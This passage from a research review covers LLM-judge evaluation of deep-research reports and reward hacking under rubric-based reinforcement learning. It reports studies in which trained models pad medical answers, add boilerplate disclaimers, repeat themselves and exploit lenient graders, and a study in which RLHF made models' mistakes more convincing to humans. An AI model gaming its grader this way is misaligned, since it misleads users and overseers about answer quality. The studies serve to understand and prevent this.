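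The test used only one reviewer, so it cannot establish how much experts would agree with each other. The elaborate procedure also gained little on this test, since GPT-5.5 matched 67 of the 80 overall preferences when it just read both reports and chose. The figures for reasoning and synthesis do not establish that the judge distinguished the two, because the same agreement could arise if the reviewer and the judge both let their overall impression of a report influence each score.

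The scores for different dimensions are still closely related. Across the nine systems, reasoning has a correlation of 0.97 with both synthesis and responsiveness, although the judge scored reasoning and responsiveness in separate calls and by different procedures. A halo effect within a single call cannot explain the correlation between those two. Either the higher-scoring systems really are better at both, or the judge has a bias, perhaps toward longer reports, that affects both procedures.

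Scores on these dimensions do sometimes diverge. In another set of reports, from seven systems, LongCat scored highest for insight (76.41) but second-lowest for readability (32.99). The judge could evidently rate a report's analysis highly and its presentation poorly. LongCat's lead in insight needs independent confirmation, however, because LongCat is a product of Meituan, where many of the researchers work, and some of them helped develop it.

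Wu and colleagues also ran a more direct test using controlled rewrites. An AI system edited 40 reports in three ways: to improve them, to make them worse, or to change them without affecting their quality. The edits changed analysis, synthesis, qualifications and presentation, but kept the facts and topics. The researchers then tested whether the change in a grading method's score identified the kind of edit. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

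| Method | Improved | Worse | Same quality | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 65% |
| CompareDR's criteria, one report at a time | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 41% |
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 41% |

The first two rows used the same judge, so comparing reports seems to have helped a lot. RACE used a different judge, which makes its result harder to compare. The researchers also chose each method's threshold for calling a tie on these same examples, so all the results are somewhat inflated.

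CompareDR correctly judged the dimension each edit was meant to change in 21 of 25 cases for readability, 32 of 56 for reasoning and only 8 of 22 for synthesis. Its synthesis score was therefore hardly better than guessing at detecting such changes, even though it had agreed with the reviewer on 73% of ordinary pairs. Ordinary reports differ in many ways at once, so a judge can often pick the one with the better synthesis without assessing synthesis.

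The edits may not have been perfect examples. Human reviewers confirmed that all 120 had the intended effect, which suggests that the reviewers were lenient. The editing plans also did not hold length constant, so some of the success with improved reports could come from added text.

### Finer criteria and expert guidance

Another way to make a judge more precise is to tell it more about what to look for. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies 101 detailed criteria to every report and adds guidance for each of 50 tasks. For each task, an expert listed what a competent report should contain, in statements that a judge could check, and another expert in the same field reviewed the list.

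They tested these additions on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. The table shows the average results for five LLM judges and Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the judges.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement on pairs | Alpha between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| 101 criteria | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
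| 101 criteria and expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 79% | – |

The guidance improved agreement with the experts, while dividing the dimensions into 101 criteria did not. The guidance probably helped because a judge can apply a criterion such as "sound analysis" much better when it is given the conclusions an expert would expect. But this kind of guidance rewards a report for making expected points. The judge has only the general criteria for recognizing a good point that the expert did not think of.

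*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured depth only by the facts a report covers. It built trees of linked topics from Wikipedia and had a judge check whether a report covered each link. *Breadth* is coverage of the main branches, and *depth* is how far the report follows a chain of links within them. The judge's decisions agreed well with people's (macro-averaged F1 of 0.89). These clear definitions can distinguish a broad report from a detailed one, but a report could score highly for depth by repeating a chain of facts from Wikipedia without drawing any conclusion from them.

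The correlations between systems' average scores on these benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Scores compared | Systems | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Insight and comprehensiveness | 16 | 0.99 |
| CompareDR | Reasoning and synthesis | 9 | 0.97 |
| CompareDR | Reasoning and responsiveness | 9 | 0.97 |
| DEER | Analytical soundness and meeting the request | 16 | 0.93 |
| DRBench Pro | Depth and breadth | 16 | 0.82 |
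| DEER | Analytical soundness and sufficient evidence | 16 | −0.21 |

DEER's score for sufficient evidence is the exception because it is measured differently. A program extracts the report's claims, checks them against the cited sources and calculates how well the evidence covers them. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search scored 6.21 out of 10 for analytical soundness and 4.16 for evidence, while OpenAI's deep research agent scored 5.33 and 6.89. So a system can collect more evidence and analyze it less well. Han and colleagues suggest that outside information may blur a report's argument. But the negative correlation is partly due to their choice of systems, since half of the systems could not search the web and so had less evidence to cite.

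### Telling the judge to be harsh

In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to spread out a judge's scores by giving it a written description of each one. The judge, GPT-5.1, gives each report a single score from 1 to 10 for the depth and quality of its analysis. A 5 means a basic analysis that misses many important aspects, and a 7 means some depth but not enough critical thinking. The instructions include "BE HARSH" and label an 8 "RARE", a 9 "VERY RARE" and a 10 "ALMOST NEVER".

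The scores still clustered. Eight models' averages ranged only from 5.8 to 7.2, and in the five examples the researchers print, the judge gave four 7s and a 6. The instructions may have kept scores below 8, but they did not make the judge use the whole scale.

Xie and colleagues report strong agreement between their automatic scores and experts' scores. However, they describe the study as having 50 reports and four experts in one place, and 30 reports and two experts in another. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.83. In the five printed examples, the automatic and expert scores for depth differed by less than four points out of 100.

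Their main experiment helps explain the high correlations between dimensions. Each task comes with a fixed collection of web pages, which the researchers enlarged by adding misleading and irrelevant pages. They measured how many key points from the useful pages each report covered. They call these points "insights", but each one is a fact of at most 12 words, such as which neural network a study used.

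With the smaller collections (64,000 tokens), coverage and depth had a correlation of 0.96 across the eight models. But when the collections grew to 512,000 tokens, coverage fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points and depth rose by half a point out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4's coverage fell from 55.3% to 41.8%, while its depth score rose from 70.7 to 72.0. The two scores therefore measure different things, even though they are highly correlated across models. Better models did better on both, which presumably also helps explain RACE's 0.99.

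This is more encouraging for discriminant validity than for validity itself. A report that misses important evidence should usually have a weaker analysis, but the judge receives only the question and the report, so it cannot easily detect what is missing and may be scoring how analytical the report sounds.

### Experts grading whole pieces of work

A judge with a list of criteria can confirm that a report contains an important finding without noticing that the finding is buried on page nine. People who need to use the report are more likely to notice. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task.

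GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. Coverage scores would miss that difficulty, which is a failure of synthesis, because a report that lists every finding includes the key ones. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of using them to judge research.

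The 17-point gap reflects one employer's standards and tasks, and another organization might grade the same models differently. Hand grading also requires graders who know the work well, so it is hard to repeat with many tasks and several graders. If the graders know which work came from a model, their expectations may affect the scores. CompareDR's reviewer, by contrast, did not know which system had written each report.

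In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had the researchers who originally studied each question judge the agents' results. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, and the researchers rejected both results. Using unpublished questions is a strength because an agent cannot find the answers online. The original researchers also know which results would matter and which problems a superficial analysis would overlook.

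But two rejections are very little evidence about how often agents would succeed. The authors presumably knew that an agent had done the work, and people who have already answered a question may regard a different approach as a mistake. Other experts might have been more generous, since reviewers often disagree about the novelty of research ideas.

Researchers could combine the strengths of these methods by giving unpublished questions to both people and agents, putting the reports into the same format and length, and asking several outside experts to grade them blind. Each expert could first write down the report's main finding and whether it changed their understanding of the question. If three experts each spent 30 to 60 minutes on every report, grading 100 reports would take 150 to 300 hours. Han and colleagues' automatic grading costs about $0.50 to $1 per report, or at most about $100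 for 100 reports, so developers will probably keep using LLM judges for most reports and experts for a small sample.

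## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

A rubric that ranks finished answers reasonably well may stop doing so once developers train a model to score well on it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Early training on human feedback

Developers first trained models on scores from reward models based on human preferences. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the resulting gain in reward came from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences, covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They then grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards in each group before and after training. On WebGPT, improvement within the groups accounted for only 2%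 of the gain, and the rest came from writing longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. LLM judges then compared both kinds of trained model with the original.

| Data | Average length in tokens, before → after normal training | Gain not due to length | Win rate, normal training | Win rate, length-only training |
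|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training a model only for length must have improved its answers in some way besides making them longer. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained for length won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description instead.

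*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of the wrong outputs. For answers, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

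*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original study's code. The training code cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the texts. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full texts, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human ratings.

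In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and argue that real raters often can't check long sources either. Their experiment is still good evidence that training against a grader who can't check the facts can produce convincing mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about training in general.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

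Rubrics seemed to improve on a reward model's single unexplained number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) explains that readable criteria let developers see why an answer scored well and choose what to reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of what goes wrong when models are trained on rubric scores.

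In their setup, a grader decides whether each criterion *k* holds for an answer, giving gₖ = 1 if it does and 0 if not. Each criterion has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The reward is

R = (Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. An answer earns credit for each desirable thing it does and each undesirable thing it avoids.

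Suppose the rubric for the hospital question has five criteria of weight 2 and one of weight −1:

| Criterion | Weight | Credit for brief answer | Credit for padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that better surgeons get sicker patients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States that a death rate reflects how sick the patients were | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| States that staffing affects death rates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| States that equipment affects death rates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
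| States that hygiene affects death rates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains irrelevant material | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 11 | | 5 | 8 |

The brief answer scores 5/11 (0.45) and the padded one scores 8/11 (0.73). The padded answer never draws the conclusion that resolves the puzzle, but its three remarks about hospitals in general earn more points than it loses by that omission. To reverse the ranking, the penalty for irrelevant material would need a weight of more than 4, twice that of any single point.

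The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used had no negative weights, and prohibitions were written as positive criteria. In the example, the criterion "Contains no irrelevant material" with a weight of 1 would give the same two scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each field, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but was not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

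### Credit for things an answer does not say

The first failure is that the grader credits criteria the answer does not meet. Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions and looked at the criteria the grader had just started to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Grader | Exploitation rate |
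|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions with the weak grader, the models showed the same rise as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

The rate can rise even if the grader makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose it wrongly credits 30 criteria at random between any two tests. If the model also learns to meet 45 criteria between two early tests, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If it learns to meet only 15 between two later tests, 67% are wrong. But random mistakes would not explain why the weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. On the medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped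 to 0.36. The model had learned to meet some of the rubric criteria before it began to mainly exploit the grader.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The strong grader's exploitation rates are harder to interpret because some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. In a separate comparison, the strong grader matched medical experts' marks about as well as the panel's members did (a macro-averaged F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9).

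GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the reasons into three main kinds:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them. A grader might credit "explains who refers the hard cases and why" when the answer says only who.
- *Implicit content taken as explicit* (35%): the grader fills in something the answer never states. The padded hospital answer says that skilled surgeons often treat the sickest patients, and a generous grader might assume the conclusion about death rates.
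- *Imprecise matching* (29%): the answer is on the right topic or mentions a related idea. A grader might accept "patients differ between hospitals" in place of "better surgeons get sicker patients".

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The second kind is especially damaging for synthesis. If the grader draws the conclusion itself, a model can earn full credit for listing the findings, and training gives it no extra reward for connecting them.

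*MetaRubric* (2026) independently reports the same failure. The training reward rose while stronger judges found that the answers met less of the rubric. Answers earned credit on some criteria despite containing none of the required information, which the paper calls "vacuous credit".

The model also learned less from training than readers might infer from its rising scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75, about twice the best score that the weakly graded model reached without seeing the rubric. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubric required, but it lacked information about which points would be graded. Training partly taught it to guess them.

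The researchers turned this into a warning sign by measuring how much less probability the model assigned to its rubric-guided answers once the rubric was removed. During training, this gap rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), so they could use it to tell when further training had stopped helping, without any outside judge.

### When the rubric is applied correctly

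The second failure remains when the grader is strong, because the rubric itself is incomplete. On 500 questions, the panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

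| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A finer comparison leaves out ties and takes the majority vote of the three judges on the remaining 432 questions.

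| | Untrained better without rubric | Trained better without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained better with rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained better with rubric | 304 | 69 |

When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer 18% of the time if it had won on the rubric and 14% of the time if it had lost. The rubric verdict therefore contained almost no information about which answer the judges would prefer overall (kappa = 0.02).

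However, the judges without the rubric had detailed instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score, and to rate an answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. A padded answer was bound to do badly under these instructions, and a reader who wanted thorough coverage might have judged differently.

The factual correctness result also depends on the judging instructions, which set a score of about 5 for one or two mistakes and 3 for three or four, however many claims the answer made. An answer with one mistake in ten claims would get a 5, while one with three mistakes in thirty would get a 3, despite having the same error rate. In the researchers' separate count of claims, answers that met more of the criteria asking for content contained more false claims, but their error rate was no higher. The loss of 0.85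 may therefore mean that the trained model made more claims, some of them false, rather than that each claim became less reliable. Even at the same error rate, an answer with more false medical claims can do more harm.

The same training led to different amounts of damage in the four settings:

| Field | Grader | Growth in length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 4.1 times | −2.3 |
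| Medicine | Strong | 2.8 times | −1.0 |
| Science | Weak | 2.4 times | −1.7 |
| Science | Strong | 1.6 times | −0.3 |

The medical answers scored by the strong grader lengthened more than the science answers scored by a weak grader but lost less quality, so length alone cannot explain the loss.

### Criteria that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged additions because nearly all of their criteria were *presence-based*, meaning that an answer earned points for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. *Absence-based* criteria give points for avoiding something, such as false claims or invented details. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics, about 26 per question. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

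The table shows how often the model met each kind before and after training. Multiplying the change by the weight gives each kind's approximate contribution to the total gain of 13.5 points.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic to be mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
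| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| A style or manner | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Claims that are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Something to be left out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Disclaimers made up about a twelfth of the rubric's weight but more than a fifth of the gain, presumably because a model can add nearly the same disclaimer to any medical answer. The model improved much less on specific statements, which required knowledge of the particular question.

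The absence-based criteria had too little weight to stop this. If the trained model had broken every one of them, it would have lost about 4.4 points compared with the untrained model, but it gained more than 13 on the presence-based criteria. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer can be misleading, repetitive or beside the point.

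The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. When the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relation to absence-based ones. Length and the number of presence-based criteria met would also rise together if training had lengthened the answers for some other reason. A direct test would be to train the same model on rubrics with different proportions of presence-based and absence-based criteria.

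HealthBench does not provide that test, although its rubrics are better balanced, with 76% of the weight on presence and 23% on absence. On its questions, the trained model's answers grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and lost only 0.24 points in overall quality. The researchers consider this consistent with their explanation. But the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics could not have affected how it wrote. The balance could explain only why judges with the rubric and judges without it agreed more often on HealthBench.

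### Repeats with other models and judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so luck might have affected the results. They tested the larger models only for the first failure. Two later studies found the same reversal in medicine.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on the same collections with a different grader. Its medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, chose them over the untrained model's answers 3.1% of the time. Its science answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and GPT-5.4 chose them 38.6% of the time. On the medical questions, the share of presence-based criteria the model met rose by 15.0 percentage points, and the share of absence-based criteria it met fell by 3.2 points. These changes are close to those Mahmoud and colleagues found.

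They describe the usual rubric reward as measuring *recall* (how much of the desired content an answer includes) but not *precision* (how much of the answer is necessary and correct). In medicine, training raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but lowered precision from 46.6% to 25.5%. If useful and useless sentences are about equally long, training roughly doubled the useful text and increased the rest about fivefold.

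In one of their examples, the trained model answers a question about whether allergies cause coughing. It says that they do, lists some medicines, writes "Stay well!" and signs off as Qwen. It then starts again with detailed information about allergies and coughing, signs off again, and begins a third account of the same medicines before reaching the length limit. Each restart is another chance to include something on the grader's list, and the reward has no penalty for repetition.

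*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two newer Qwen models, three times each. The smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer made the right decision for the patient. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

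The researchers also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. For the hospital question, this would be like adding the term "case mix" with no explanation. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change caused by a harmless paraphrase. These edits are stronger evidence about the incentive than the correlations, because the researchers changed the answers and measured the effect on the reward.

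They argue that the main fault is adding up separate criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missing decision with easy points, as the padded hospital answer did. To rule out length as the cause, they halved the limit on answer length during training. The answers became 42% shorter, but their score on the physicians' criteria barely changed, at 27.1, so cutting words did not restore the missing decisions. However, the original answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, and the shortened ones were still more than twice as long. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if answers were as short as the untrained model's.

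Two judges from different companies also compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The judges agree about medicine, but their verdicts on science are nearly opposite. Both of the earlier studies' comparisons in science used GPT-5.4, which is related to the judge that preferred the untrained model here. The claim that rubric training makes science answers worse may therefore depend on a preference shared by GPT models. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Its answers may have been better, or the judges may favor the same features as the grader, and human readers would be needed to tell which.

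### Padding and insight

These experiments show that a small model trained on long lists of mostly presence-based criteria will pad its medical answers, even when the grader applies the list well. They do not show that rubric training always leads to padding, or that much larger models would respond the same way. A more capable model might meet the difficult criteria more easily and so need the easy ones less. It might also be better at finding whatever the grader overlooks.

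The padding in the examples consists of lists, disclaimers and repeated advice, not pseudo-profound text. Pseudo-profound text would earn few points from a rubric that asks for particular facts. Rubrics with vaguer criteria, such as "shows depth", might encourage it, but these studies did not test that.

The rubrics also did not score insight directly. Some of the specific statements that earned points were explanations, for example that a pregnant woman's blood becomes more dilute because her plasma increases faster than her red cells. A model can learn to give such an explanation if the rubric's author thought of it. A sound point that the author did not expect does not raise the score, so training does not reward the model for finding one.

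A criterion such as "makes a non-obvious point" would reward unexpected ideas only if the grader could recognize them. The LLM judges on RQ-Bench agreed with the experts barely more than expected by chance. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to write whatever the judge considers non-obvious.

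## Attempts to train for depth without padding

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the padding and reward hacking that rubric training can cause. In the study with the most favorable result, experts compared a model's work before and after rubric training.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. Another model read 6,872 machine-learning papers and looked for an insight in each. It then wrote a research goal describing the situation that required the insight, and a rubric of ten things that a good plan must contain. Qwen3-30B received only the goal during training.

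An untrained copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless complexity, and gave credit only if it found no violation. The plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers limited each plan to 750 words but let the model reason at any length. A plan over the limit lost one point, the value of a perfect rubric score.

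Then 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Which plan is better? | Chose the trained model |
|---|---|
| Usefulness overall | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
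| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, with few unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can improve substance, because the experts had time to read closely and the training had not used their judgments. But average scores rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The word limit applied to both models, so the trained one could not win by writing thousands of words, but a 740-word plan could still have been compared with a 500-word one. The low feasibility figure also suggests that some padding remained in the form of unnecessary steps. The grader did not detect this, and its efficiency scores rose during training while those of a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, and later plans contained more superfluous details. The experts saw plans from step 100, before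 this happened.

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and chose the trained model for 31 of them. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model whatever the goal, we would expect a similar result, with about 34 unanimous choices for the trained model and 3 against it. The experts shared a general preference for the trained model, but there is little sign that they agreed about which of its plans were better.

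Goel and colleagues also trained a model on medical papers, but no experts judged its plans. On medical goals, the trained model won 69% of comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% of those judged by GPT-5, but only 29% of those judged by Claude 4 Sonnet. The evidence for improvement is therefore much weaker in medicine, the field where padding was worst in the earlier experiments.

### A reward model trained on writers' edits

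Professional writers also preferred edits chosen by a reward model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained the model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs paired with versions that expert writers had edited. They then had a language model make 20 edited versions of each of 100 new drafts, and used the reward model to score them. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit of each text from 1 (best) to 3. The average rank was 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random edits and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edits, so most of the improvement came from selecting among the edits. Between two versions, the writers preferred the one with the higher score 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than a point.

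The reward model only selected from finished texts, which exploits its weaknesses much less than reinforcement learning would. The selection did not control for length. The texts were fiction, nonfiction and product marketing, so the writers were mainly judging prose.

A further experiment partly separates prose from content. The researchers asked models to write from prompts of about 30 words, then from prompts with 150 to 200 words of detailed content. With the short prompts, the models' median scores from an updated reward model ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With the detailed prompts, the newest models reached about 7. Better content evidently raised the scores somewhat, but a person had supplied it. Rewarding good prose may therefore help a model express ideas without helping it find them.

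### What length penalties cost

A penalty that grows with length is more gradual than Goel and colleagues' limit. In the earlier rubric example, the padded hospital answer scored 8/11 and the brief one 5/11. The padded answer was 56 words longer, so a penalty of 0.005 per word would be just enough to reverse their order. But the penalty applies equally to useful words and padding, so it would also take 0.27 off the extended answer for its 53 words of figures about hospitals A and B, although those figures help the reader.

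Penalties stop answers from growing without limit. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without a penalty while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With a penalty, answers were shorter, and the reasoning and answers grew together. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing the penalty made outputs ever longer without a matching gain in correctness. Rewarding only the outcome, without a rubric, shrank outputs to almost nothing.

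A length penalty can substantially lower a model's scores if it applies to the model's reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), rubric training raised a model's score on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6. Repeating the training with a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the whole reward at 16,000 produced a score of 20.9, lower than before any rubric training. This shows that the model needed room to reason, not that its answers had to be long. Goel and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting only the final text.

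Shortening an answer also doesn't make a model keep the right things. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter length limit shortened medical answers but didn't restore the decisions they lacked.

### Teaching reward models to reject vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used *counterfactual data augmentation* to try to remove the preference for padding from the reward model itself. They took pairs of answers from its training data in which neither answer had a given fault, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to give it a pronounced form of the fault, then retrained the reward model to prefer the original winner to the rewritten answer.

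Afterwards, the reward models' preferences conflicted with people's in 32.5% of test pairs on average, down from 39.4%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the average hides large differences:

| Feature | Change in conflicts with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

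The exaggerated answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model can learn to penalize the exaggerated feature instead of ignoring it. This works for vagueness and jargon, which people in the study usually disliked, but not for lists, which they usually liked. The method did little about length, but the human votes on length were noisy, so any improvement would be hard to detect.

GPT-4o wrote the exaggerated versions in both the new training pairs and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing how GPT-4o exaggerates. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a model that writes answers. The results make it plausible that such a model would write less vaguely, but they are not evidence that its answers would have more substance.

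### Hiding part of the rubric

The remedies so far mostly target padding. Others target errors by the grader, which a model can exploit more easily when the same error earns points at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. It graded all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

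GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

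The table gives the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Claude's highest score | Claude's later score | Later gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

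Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. However, finding that point requires extra grading by a stronger judge, which dropout does not need.

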